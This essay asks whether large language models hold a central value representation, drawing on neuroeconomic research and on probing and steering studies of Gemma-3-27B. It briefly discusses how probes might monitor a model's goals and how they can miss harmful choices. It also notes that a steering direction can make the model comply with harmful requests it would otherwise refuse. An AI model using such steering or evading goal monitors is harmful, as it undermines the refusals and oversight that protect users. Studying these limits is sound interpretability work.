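# Should interpretability expect a centralized value representation inside large models?

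## The question and the ideas it needs

Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether a brain scores its options on one internal scale before choosing. Researchers who look inside artificial neural networks now face a version of the same disagreement. Some networks reliably prefer certain outcomes to others, and anyone trying to find the source of those preferences needs some idea whether to look for one score in one place or many small influences spread through the network.

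Suppose a person can have either a glass of apple juice or two dollars, and takes the juice. Their brain may have assigned a number to each option and chosen the larger. Or they may have taken the juice because they were thirsty, without their brain ever working out what the two dollars were worth. An onlooker would see the same choice either way. *Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* (2010) describes an experiment in which people in a brain scanner worked for juice or for money. Expecting the two rewards produced partly overlapping brain activity, which is consistent with the brain valuing both on a common scale but doesn't prove that it does.

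Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google, two tasks at a time and had it choose which one to complete. Their pool of 6,000 tasks included a request for a romantic comedy scene and a physics problem in which a 2.3 kg steel ball hits a stationary 4.5 kg one. The model performs billions of arithmetic operations between reading the two task descriptions and writing the first word of its answer. These operations may or may not compute a score for each task.

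### One shared scale or many separate judgements

A *common currency* is a single scale on which a system scores different kinds of options so that it can compare them. *Under construction*, a review of research on the frontal lobes, gives the example of a customer choosing a cake from a baker's display case. The customer's brain combines everything attractive about each cake into one estimate of how rewarding it would be, then compares the estimates. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires the scale to represent how much better one cake is than another, not just which one is better. The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue against a stricter version of the idea, in which an option's score does not depend on what other options are available.

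*Neural Economics and the Biological Substrates of Valuation* (Montague and Berns, 2002) gives a fairly simple argument for expecting such a scale. An animal must constantly choose between acts that have no natural common measure, such as whether to keep nibbling at its last kill or chase new prey, or whether to go on drinking at a pond or look for food nearby. The paper concludes that the animal has to convert all these options into some internal currency.

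An agent can also choose by *attribute-specific valuation*, a separate evaluation of each feature of an option, such as taste, cost or risk, which need not enter any overall score. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, describe the idea as comparing cost with cost and taste with taste. In Hayden and Niv's example, someone hunting for an apartment might pick the dimension that matters most and take the apartment that does best on it, or might compare the apartments on price, size and neighbourhood in turn and take whichever wins most often. Neither method needs a total for any apartment. Sripada notes that separate evaluations can also be the first step towards a total, so finding them inside a brain or a network does not count against a common currency, which depends on whether anything adds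 them up.

*Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (Walasek and Brown, 2023) shows what adding up involves with an example of a university hiring decision. Candidate A has an h-index (a measure of research output based on citations) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. To put both candidates on one scale, the committee needs an exchange rate between teaching and research. If a point of teaching is worth *k* points of h-index, A scores 62 + 4*k* and B scores 40 + 7*k*, so B wins whenever *k* is more than about 7.3. Walasek and Brown hold that no such *k* exists. In their view, research and teaching are judged by different standards, and a committee that looks only at these two people has to decide which standard to use. Much of the dispute about brains is over whether anything in the brain acts as such an exchange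 rate.

Most of the search for a possible common currency in the brain has centred on the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), just above the eye sockets, and the neighbouring ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), nearer the midline. Both are natural candidates because they respond to the value of many different kinds of things.

"Value" has several senses, and the evidence often bears on only one. *As-if utility* is a number that an observer assigns to each option to summarise past choices. *Mechanistic value* is a quantity inside the system that represents how good an option is and causes the choice. Gilg and colleagues also separate evaluative representations from descriptive ones. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. Finally, *option value* is how good an available option is, and *progress value* is how well the current attempt is going.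 For example, a climber can be doing badly on a mountain that she would still choose over any other.

### How a language model holds information, and how to test it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. In Gemma-3-27B the list has 5,376 entries. This running state is the *residual stream*, and it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's state separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying such models, writes the update in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

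$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x)$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Each block adds its output to the state and passes the result on. The state at any depth is therefore the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier blocks, so it is a natural place to look for a quantity that many parts of the network share.

A list of 5,376 numbers is also a point in a space with 5,376 axes. An *activation direction* is a line in that space, and states further along it have more of some property. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) lists refusal, sentiment, truth and political belief among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. A direction usually draws on many of the numbers, so it can be a single quantity without corresponding to a single artificial neuron.

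In a toy example with two entries, the state is (5, 10) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Researchers read the state along the direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A *linear probe* is this calculation plus a constant, using a direction that researchers have fitted to many examples with known answers. Gilg and colleagues, for instance, fitted their direction to predict how highly each task ranked in the model's own choices.

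A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it or how the network organises it. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) raises this last point about the many separate probes for sentiment, truth and attitude to risk. Those probes may be reading independent modules, or they may all be reading one general signal.

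To learn whether a quantity affects a network's choices, researchers have to change it. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the state while the network runs. Adding it twice turns (5, 10) into (6.2, 11.6), and the reading rises from 11 to 13. If the network's choices also shift, the direction can influence them, at least under steering. *Ablation* removes part of the activity. Here that means subtracting the direction eleven times, which leaves (−1.6, 1.2) and a reading of zero. If the choices stay the same, either the network did not need that direction or it had the same information somewhere else, and ablation alone cannot show which.

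*Patching* replaces activity instead of adding or deleting it. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, describes taking the activation that one input produces, inserting it at the corresponding place during a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. In the example above, a researcher might save the state at one token when the physics problem is listed first and insert it into a run where the comedy scene is listed first. If the answer changes, the inserted state carried something that helps determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats all three interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, and limits the conclusion to a specified range of inputs. The range matters because a direction that governs choices between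 homework problems may do nothing when the model is managing a server.

A language model can play many characters, and its preferences change with the character. This complication has no obvious counterpart in the brain. The character a model is playing is called its *persona*, which by default is a helpful assistant. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma that it was a mathematician to its core, the steel-ball problem was among its three favourite tasks and the romantic comedy was among its three least favourite. So even if researchers find a clear internal score, they still need to determine whether it belongs to one persona or is shared by all of them.

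### Three meanings of "centralized"

People who say that value is centralized may mean that it has *one location*, *one scale*, or *one bottleneck*. One location means that the parts that carry value lie together, in one brain area or one small set of a network's components. One scale is the common currency already defined. One bottleneck is a single internal quantity through which everything that affects a choice must pass. The final answer is not an interesting bottleneck, since every choice ends in an answer.

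The hiring committee can have any of these without the other two. Suppose the secretary keeps every rating in one folder, with research and teaching in separate columns that nobody converts to a common scale, and an unrecorded interview also sways the members. The committee then has one location for its ratings but no shared scale, and the interview affects the decision without going through the folder.

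Suppose instead that each member marks both candidates out of 100 using an agreed formula and keeps the marks at home. University rules exclude anyone without a work permit before the marks are considered. This committee has one scale, but its marks are kept in separate homes, and the permit rule affects the outcome without changing them.

Or suppose the members simply vote, some caring only about research and others only about teaching. What they know about the candidates can now affect the decision only through the margin of votes, so the margin is a bottleneck. But it does not measure how good either candidate is, because it would change with a different rival. It also exists only in the pattern of raised hands around the table, much as a direction in a network can be one quantity and still be spread over thousands of neurons.

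Hayden and Niv describe how a swarm of honeybees chooses a hive site with hardly any centralization. The sites differ on roughly twenty dimensions, and each scout samples only three or four of them, poorly, before returning to signal how good the site seemed. Sites with more supporters attract still more, until one site wins. No bee needs a full score for any site. Yet the number of supporters rises with the quality of the site, so a researcher who counted them could easily mistake the count for the swarm's valuation. Anyone who finds a value-like signal in a brain or a network could make the same mistake.

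Real findings also mix the three meanings. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand activate the human OFC over the same range, and argues that the brain must still keep the two rewards distinct to act on them. That would be one scale without one merged signal, and the review reserves "common currency" for the merged signal, which is narrower than the usual sense. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) silenced part of the OFC in rats, and the rats went on choosing as before, so a region linked to value need not be a bottleneck. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues found a direction in Gemma that predicts and steers the model's choices, yet removing it hardly changes what the model picks.

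### What depends on the answer

The question matters in practice because developers want to read and change a model's goals. If those goals were in one central representation, developers could use a probe to monitor it for high values assigned to harmful outcomes, whatever the model wrote. They could also try to correct a bad goal by editing the representation. If the goals are scattered, developers need many probes and have no obvious way to know when they have enough, and a correction in one place may leave the same tendency intact elsewhere.

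The three meanings have different implications for interpretability. One location would mostly save effort by narrowing the search. One scale would make a probe fitted on familiar choices informative about unfamiliar ones, because the model would represent both on that scale. Only a bottleneck would give much assurance, because without one a model can arrive at a harmful choice by a route that the probe does not cover. Steering requires less than monitoring, because a direction can be useful for changing behaviour even if the network has other ways of reaching the same decision.

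Personas make monitoring harder still. Developers fit a probe while the model plays particular characters, usually the helpful assistant, and Gilg and colleagues warn that the probe may be inaccurate when the model plays another. Anyone with access to a model's internals can also use a direction that steers it well. The direction that steers Gemma's choice between tasks can also make it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

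## What consistent choice does and does not reveal

The main theorem behind as-if utility comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem gives the exact conditions under which numbers can summarise an agent's choices, none of which concerns what happens inside the agent.

### From choices to a utility function

The theorem deals with lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. A certain outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

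- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers L to M, it also prefers a ticket that gives L with some probability, and N otherwise, to a ticket that gives M with the same probability, and N otherwise.

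Real agents can fail any of these. For instance, on Walasek and Brown's view of incommensurable values, a hiring committee may have no preference between a better researcher and a better teacher, yet not be indifferent between them, which violates completeness.

If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, and only then, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

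$$U(L) = p_1u(x_1) + p_2u(x_2) + \dots + p_nu(x_n)$$

Here outcome *x*₁ has probability *p*₁, and so on.

Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011), in *Does the brain calculate value?*, use a choice of sandwiches to explain why a ranking isn't always enough to predict a choice. If a customer prefers ham to cheese and cheese to houmous, we can't tell from her ranking whether she would take cheese for certain or a coin flip between ham and houmous, because that depends on how much better each sandwich is than the next. We can measure this by offering her cheese against gambles between ham and houmous with different chances of ham. If we set the utility of ham at 1 and houmous at 0, and she is indifferent when the chance of ham is 70%, cheese has a utility of 0.7. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, so she should take the cheese.

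The observer can also use the numbers to predict choices she has not yet been offered. A 40% chance of cheese, with houmous otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A 30% chance of ham, with houmous otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.30, so she should prefer the ham lottery. This prediction relies on independence, which lets the observer replace the cheese in a larger lottery with the gamble she likes equally well.

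The scale has no fixed zero or unit, and Vlaev and colleagues compare it to Celsius and Fahrenheit. Utilities of 10, 24 and 30 for the three sandwiches would predict the same choices as 0, 0.7 and 1. Saying that she likes ham three times as much as houmous is therefore meaningless, but we can still say that the step from houmous to cheese is bigger than the step from cheese to ham.

This is as-if utility. The observer inferred the 0.7 from the customer's choices, and the theorem would still apply if the customer had looked up every answer in an enormous table. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry. Utilities that researchers fit to a language model's choices are also as-if utilities.

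Inconsistent choices also don't show that an agent has no internal values. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of risky choice, assigns a value to every lottery but gives extra weight to the difference between a certain outcome and a nearly certain one. An agent that actually worked this way would violate independence, even though it scored every option before choosing.

Choices can still rule some mechanisms out. Suppose a renter choosing between two flats takes the bigger one if the rents differ by less than £100, and otherwise takes the cheaper one. Flat 1 costs £1,000 and has 60 square metres, flat 2 costs £1,080 and has 70, and flat 3 costs £1,160 and has 80. She picks 2 over 1 and 3 over 2, because the rents are close. But she picks 1 over 3, because it is £160 cheaper. She will make the same choices every time, yet no fixed scores for the three flats could produce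 them.

Psychologists work out how people choose by comparing their choices with those that different decision processes predict. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice* (2025) describes five studies that used computational models to identify the process behind people's choices and then compared it with the participants' own accounts, which were often highly accurate. The method depends on the candidate processes predicting different choices, but some very different processes predict the same ones.

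### Whether the mechanism matters

Some economists study choice without asking what mechanism produces it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended this position against colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and brain science into economics. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, reports that they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, so that an agent prefers *x* to *y* if and only if it would choose *x* over *y* when given the opportunity. A brain scan can't contradict a theory that makes no claim about brains. *A Verdict on Mindless Economics*, a commentary on their essay, concedes this point and compares using brain evidence against such a theory to using a study of cats to disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

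Bernheim (2008) makes the argument in more detail in *Neuroeconomics*. Economists want to know how conditions such as prices and taxes affect what people buy. Neuroeconomists study how those conditions produce brain activity and how that activity produces a purchase. An economist doesn't need to decide between two theories of this process if they predict the same purchases, and can in principle test them by looking at purchases if they predict different ones.

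Neuroeconomists had compared the mind to a firm. Economists once treated firms as black boxes that turned labour and capital into goods, and they learned a lot by looking inside. Bernheim replies that firms are part of the subject of economics because people trade with one another inside them, whereas nobody trades inside a mind. He also thinks a Russian doll is a better image than a black box, because a model of neurons has further unexplained machinery inside it, and economists should not have to open every layer down to string theory. But he doesn't dismiss neuroeconomics, because brain measurements might help when the purchasing data that economists need are missing or poor.

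Neuroeconomists largely reply that they are asking a different question. Vlaev and colleagues point out that a theory of how brains choose cannot be neutral about mechanism, since the mechanism is its subject. Other critics think Gul and Pesendorfer are wrong even about economics. *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* accuses them of arbitrarily dismissing only some of the variables in the decision process. Moscati describes the objection that a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences, so a customer who leaves the ham sandwich may dislike ham or think this ham has gone off. Game theory also relies on players' preferences between situations they could never choose between, because those situations depend on what other players do.

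The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends the economists on milder grounds. As Moscati reports, she argues that leaving the box closed lets them avoid committing to claims about psychological processes they know little about, though she accepts that opening it may be worthwhile when people systematically violate the theory. Moscati concludes that the dispute is about the advantages and disadvantages of opening the box.

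That trade-off looks different to someone who wants to monitor a neural network's goals. Bernheim's argument assumes that researchers can, at least in principle, observe the choices they care about. But developers most want to predict a model's choices in situations where a bad one would be disastrous, and they can't safely collect many examples.

### Where a common currency could operate

Sripada tries to defend the common currency against its critics by separating several claims that both sides tend to merge. One distinction is between as-if utility and mechanistic value. Sripada's preprint calls the as-if version "representational", which refers to theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, not to anything a brain represents. The published article calls it "formal" or "axiomatic". The mechanistic version is an empirical claim about how the brain chooses, and Sripada accepts that it could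 be false for some kinds of choice.

The mechanistic version doesn't specify when the agent uses the currency. An agent with a *decision-phase* currency compares the values of its options as it chooses. An agent with a *learning-phase* currency uses values only to learn how to act. The standard example is a policy gradient algorithm, which learns from reward. The learner has a probability for each possible act in each situation. It tries acts, adds up the rewards that follow, and raises the probabilities of acts that led to more reward. Once it has learned, it chooses using only the probabilities. For example, a learner that plays rock, paper, scissors well ends up with a probability of one third for each move, which determines how often it plays rock but doesn't represent the value of playing rock.

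Hayden and Niv count such algorithms as a way to choose without value. Sripada replies that the algorithms still use a common currency, because the total reward used in learning combines food, safety and anything else the agent wants on one scale.

Training uses a common currency to compare acts, but the trained agent may not contain one. Suppose act A yields a reward of 10 and act B yields 9. A policy gradient learner will eventually choose A almost every time. It will do the same if B yields nothing, so its final choice probabilities hardly distinguish a small advantage from a huge one. Sripada's own definition requires a common currency to represent the sizes of such differences. Researchers who look for values in a trained network are examining the finished agent, so the use of a common currency during training gives them little reason to expect one there.

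Sripada also distinguishes an *options-level* currency, in which values are assigned to the things the agent chooses between, from a *meta-level* currency, in which they are assigned to the agent's own systems or strategies for choosing. Sripada needs the meta-level currency because many neuroscientists think the brain has several decision systems that work differently, such as one that plans by imagining the consequences of each act and another that repeats acts that were rewarded before.

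In Sripada's example, a planning system gives option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while a system trained by policy gradient recommends B without assigning values. A score can't be compared directly with a recommendation, but the brain could still estimate how accurate, fast and effortful each system is, and follow the more worthwhile one. As evidence, Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people planned more when accurate choices earned more, but only where planning improved accuracy. A simple rule of planning whenever the stakes are high would not produce that pattern.

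*Multiple Decision-Making Systems and the Common Currency Hypothesis* is more sceptical, concluding that some decision systems probably contain a common currency and others do not, and that a single currency is unlikely to arbitrate between them. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes how the same person can then value the same thing differently under different conditions, because incompatible systems are in control at different times.

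The theory of several systems therefore conflicts with a common currency that is one options-level scale for every choice, but not with a scale inside one system. The meta-level currency is still in dispute. Sripada's evidence for it comes from particular contests, such as planning against habit, so it may not extend to every system in the brain.

Even a real meta-level currency would reveal little about an agent's goals. Suppose the brain in Sripada's example follows the policy gradient system because it is faster. The agent then does B, although the only option values it contains are 12 for A and 4 for B. A researcher who found those values and read them correctly would wrongly predict A.

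### Choosing without scoring the options

Vlaev and colleagues arrange theories of choice along a spectrum. At one end, the agent gives each option a stable value and picks the one with the highest value. In the middle, the agent computes values, but those values or the resulting choice depend on what else is available. At the other end, the agent only compares options. They liken this to a pan balance, which tips towards the heavier item without showing what either one weighs.

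*Elimination by aspects* is one of the oldest such models. The chooser takes the most important feature, drops every option that lacks it, and moves on to the next feature until one option remains. A renter might drop every flat above £1,200, then those without a second bedroom, then those far from a station. The renter never gives any flat an overall score. Sripada replies that people learn which shortcuts work well for which problems, and so use value to pick the shortcut. But this is again a meta-level value, because it is assigned to the shortcut and not to any of the flats.

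In *decision by sampling*, the chooser compares each attribute of an option with examples from memory and counts the wins. Suppose someone remembers prices of £5, £10, £15, £30, £80 and £300. A prize of £20 beats three of them, £40 beats four and £100 beats five. Going from £20 to £40 adds one win, but adding another takes a further £60. The chooser behaves as if each extra pound were worth less than the last (diminishing marginal utility), but only because small amounts are more common in memory than large ones. Each option has a counter for its wins, and the chooser picks the option whose counter reaches a threshold first.

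Vlaev and colleagues emphasise that this process never calculates value. Still, anyone who recorded from the counters would find a number for each option that tended to rise faster for better options, and could easily mistake it for the option's value. In the model, choices will also be stable if people keep comparing options with the same examples, so Vlaev and colleagues don't accept stability as evidence against comparison-based models.

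Other models compare options *attribute by attribute*. In decision field theory, a buyer choosing between two cars might shift attention back and forth between cost and safety. A running total moves towards the car that does better on the attribute the buyer is considering, and the buyer chooses when the total has moved far enough towards one car. Vlaev and colleagues list this among the models that never compute the value of a whole option. Sripada cites the same model as evidence for a common currency, because differences in cost and safety have to be on one scale before the buyer can add them. Both are right, because the model puts differences between the cars on a shared scale without giving either car a score.

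### Two mechanisms that make the same choices

This kind of model creates a problem for anyone trying to find values in a network. Imagine a network that chooses between two tasks based on how interesting and how easy they are. Task X scores 3 for interest and 1 for ease, while task Y scores 2 for interest and 4 for ease. Interest has a weight of 2 and ease a weight of 1.

Mechanism A scores each task. X gets 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and Y gets 2 × 2 + 4 = 8, so A chooses Y. Mechanism B never scores a task. One channel compares the tasks on interest and votes +2 for X. Another compares them on ease and votes −3. The votes meet only at the action, where they come to −1, so B chooses Y too. The two mechanisms agree on every possible pair of tasks, because they do the same sum in a different order. If *a* stands for interest and *b* for ease:

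$$(2a_X + b_X) - (2a_Y + b_Y) = 2(a_X - a_Y) + (b_X - b_Y)$$

No experiment that records only which task the network picks can tell them apart.

A linear probe fitted to the stage where the network holds the attributes can't distinguish the two mechanisms. It will read 2*a* + *b* perfectly in both, giving 7 for X and 8 for Y, but in B the probe itself does the adding. Something similar can happen in brain research. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* warns that an apparently common signal may be an artefact.

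Steering doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms either. Adding (0.6, 0.3) to X's attributes moves X along the probe's direction and raises its reading from 7 to 8.5. Both mechanisms switch to X, because steering changes the attributes before the mechanisms diverge. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene after A has computed its scores.

| Intervention | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
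| None | 7 against 8: chooses Y | +2 − 3 = −1: chooses Y |
| Steer X by (0.6, 0.3) | 8.5 against 8: chooses X | +3.2 − 2.7 = +0.5: chooses X |
| Remove ease before the scoring stage | 6 against 4: chooses X | +2: chooses X |
| Remove the ease channel after the scoring stage | 7 against 8: chooses Y | +2: chooses X |
| Overwrite X's stored score with 9 | 9 against 8: chooses X | no stored score to overwrite |
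| Change X to (5, 5) but hold its stored score at 7 | 7 against 8: chooses Y | no stored score to hold; +6 + 1 = +7: chooses X |

Removing the ease channel after the scoring stage has no effect on A, because the scores already include ease. In B, it removes one of the two votes and changes the outcome. Removing ease before the scoring stage would not distinguish A from B, because it changes both choices.

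The last row is the most direct test for a bottleneck. Researchers hold the suspected quantity fixed, change everything else about the option, and see whether the choice still responds. They have to fix the stored score itself, because if they only forced the probe's reading of the attributes back to 7, both mechanisms would choose Y. In this example, both depend on X's attributes only through 2*a* + *b*.

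Neither reading a value from a network nor steering its choices with that value proves that the value is a bottleneck. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, finds a similar gap in research on whether language models have internal states that work like pleasure and pain. Researchers have found states that affect what models do, but Williams argues that these could instead be preferences, judgements of value or part of a role the model is playing.

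The later interventions also have limits in a real network. A transformer can keep an attribute in its residual stream long after using it to compute a score, so finding ease in a late layer doesn't show that the network works like B. If removing ease there doesn't change the network's choices, that doesn't show it works like A either, because, as with any ablation, there may be a second copy. A network can also combine the two mechanisms, computing a score for every task while ease also affects the action directly. Overwriting the score would often change that network's choices, just as in A. Researchers would have to hold the score fixed and vary ease to discover the direct effect.

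## Brain recordings and imaging

Most of the evidence for a common currency in the brain is correlational. Researchers infer how much a person or monkey values each option from the choices they make, then look for brain activity that rises or falls with those values. Electrodes let them do this one neuron at a time. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual method in humans, tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels. A voxel 3 mm across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two different populations inside it can look like one signal.

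### Neurons that follow the value of a juice

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys that were choosing between two juices. They varied the amounts on offer to measure the exchange rate between the juices. Suppose a monkey picks one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, picks four drops of apple over one of grape, and is indifferent between one drop of grape and three of apple. A drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to this monkey, and researchers can put every offer on one scale, with two drops of grape worth six of apple.

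Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three types of neuron from that experiment:

- *Offer value* cells follow the value of one particular juice on offer.
- *Chosen value* cells follow the value of whichever juice the monkey takes.
- *Taste* cells signal which juice the monkey takes, but not how much it is worth.

These three variables explained the activity of the OFC neurons significantly better than many others, including the sum of the two offers' values and the difference between those values. The chosen value cells are the best evidence of a common scale. Within one session, more grape juice is always worth more, so an offer value cell could be tracking the number of drops rather than their value. A chosen value cell responds about equally to two drops of grape and six of apple, which have little in common except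 how much the monkey wants them.

Many neurons in the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex carry information about the identity of a reward. In *Absence of Spatial Tuning in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, 65% of the neurons tested there in one monkey and 54% in another responded differently to different juices at some point in a trial.

Later experiments varied more than the type and amount of juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list studies in which OFC neurons also reflected how long the monkey had to wait for the juice, how likely it was to arrive and how much effort it took to get. In one of them, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of female hindquarters, and OFC neurons followed the combined value of the juice and the picture. Rats may be different, because separate groups of cells in the rat OFC encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, which looks more like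 attribute-specific valuation.

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Cambridge used bundles, options that each contain two rewards. The researchers found bundles that a monkey chose equally often, which let them change what was in an option without changing its value. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a page from the laboratory, shows a neuron responding similarly to equally preferred bundles with different amounts of juice. The neuron responded more strongly to a preferred bundle, even when it had less of one juice.

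Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, instead changed the value of a bundle of rewards while keeping its contents the same. As the monkeys drank, they tired of some rewards faster than others. Their choices shifted accordingly, and so did the responses of their orbitofrontal neurons, which would not have happened if those neurons encoded only the amount of liquid.

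### One region for food, goods and money

The human experiments cover a wider range of rewards. In *Evidence for a common representation of decision values for dissimilar goods*, Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) scanned people while they made real purchasing decisions about food, non-food goods and gambles for money. Activity in a single area of the vmPFC tracked how much they valued the items in all three categories.

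An overlap like this can occur without a common scale. Suppose activity in the area rises by one unit for every pound someone would pay for a snack, but by only half a unit for every pound they would pay for a mug. The area would track the value of both, but a snack worth £3 to them would give a reading of 3 and a mug worth £4 a reading of 2. If their brain selected the item with the higher reading, they would pick the snack even though they would pay more for the mug.

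A 2011 experiment by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher could detect this kind of mismatch. Participants chose between options involving money, food and water, such as a small amount of water for certain or a larger amount that they might not get. From such choices, researchers can work out how much food is worth a given sum to each person, and then check whether brain activity implies the same exchange rate. Walasek and Brown, though sceptical about a common currency, report that the posterior part of the vmPFC and OFC tracks the exchange rate between money and food, and between money and attractive faces. Researchers in Oxford plotted activity in the same voxels against pleasantness ratings for different basic rewards, and the lines had nearly the same slope and starting point.

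Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, combined earlier imaging studies in a meta-analysis and concluded that a few brain areas appear to encode value on a common scale, and that the main one is a subregion of the vmPFC and OFC. Ten of the studies they surveyed involved rewards other than money, including drinks, a good reputation, attractive faces and the avoidance of pain. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating, cites a meta-analysis in which four regions responded to the value of rewards in general, but only the vmPFC responded to the value of each type of reward separately.

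Most of these studies used only rewards, so the signals that seem to represent value may really represent attention or arousal. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* distinguishes value, which is how good or bad something is, from saliency, which is how much it matters. A large prize is high in both, whereas a severe electric shock has low value and high saliency. If an experiment offers only good things, value and saliency rise together, which makes their signals hard to separate.

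Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people sums of money that came with painful shocks. When an offer appeared, the vmPFC tracked its value. This counts against a pure saliency signal, because an offer of a lot of money with a severe shock is very salient but may not be worth taking. When people then committed to a choice, the vmPFC stopped tracking value and tracked their confidence instead. A researcher who measured the region only at that point could mistake confidence for value.

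### Shared and separate codes side by side

An average over a region can also hide differences between the neurons within it. If one set of neurons encodes the value of food and another the value of mugs, and the two sets are mixed together, every voxel will respond to both.

Daniel McNamee, Antonio Rangel and John O'Doherty tested for this in 2013. People in a scanner bid up to €4 for foods, sums of money and non-food consumer goods. The researchers removed the overall rise and fall in activity that earlier studies had relied on. Using the finer pattern that remained across many voxels, they trained a classifier, which works much like a linear probe, to distinguish items a person valued highly from items they valued less. They trained it on one category and tested it on a different one.

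In an upper part of the vmPFC, a classifier trained on any one of the three categories also worked on the other two. Classifiers did not transfer this way lower down, in the medial OFC, where the researchers found separate codes for the value of food (towards the back) and trinkets (towards the front). They found no separate code for money, perhaps because money is valuable only for what it can buy. Data from Chib and colleagues' experiment showed the same arrangement.

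People who bid nothing didn't have to press a button, so the classifier might have detected preparation for a button press. When the researchers left out the zero bids, they still found the shared code, but only at a more lenient statistical threshold. They also found it in the earlier data, where every bid required a response. A more basic limit is that the classifier sorted items only into high and low value. Its success shows that brain activity changes in a similar direction as foods and trinkets become more valuable, but not that a €2 food and a €2 trinket produce the same activity.

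Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between 10 shekels for certain and a lottery, such as a 45% chance of 50 shekels. The lottery appeared as text in some trials and as a recorded voice in others. For the 26 people they scanned, a classifier trained on the written lotteries could decode the value of the spoken ones, and vice versa. The vmPFC tracked value in both formats. The auditory cortex also responded to value, but only for spoken lotteries, and a higher visual area did so only for written ones. Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, report that the frontal cortex contains both value codes specific to one sense and value codes shared across senses.

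The brain may need the separate codes to compute the shared one. McNamee and colleagues give the example of salted peanuts and a soda. Which is worth more depends on whether someone is short of salt or thirsty, so the brain has to represent what each item is before valuing it. They found that the central OFC and many other areas encode an item's category regardless of its value.

It is much less clear how the brain gets from the features of an option to its value. *Under construction* criticizes the common-currency model for not explaining how the brain assigns a number to, say, a buttercream-frosted dessert. On the usual account, signals about separate attributes arise in many regions and come together in the vmPFC.

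Recordings from single neurons suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) may organise the same offers in more than one way. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 OFC neurons in two monkeys as they chose between juices that took more or less effort to obtain. Some neurons tracked the value of a particular juice, regardless of the effort required. Others tracked the value of the high-effort offer or the low-effort offer, regardless of the juice. Someone looking for a single value code there would find at least two, each correctly tracking the value of an offer.

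### Value signals in much of the brain

Besides the OFC, vmPFC and sensory areas, researchers have found activity that follows value in the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from reward, and in the posterior cingulate cortex. In *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, researchers recorded from neurons in four regions of the monkey brain and found some of the variables involved in learning from reward in all four.

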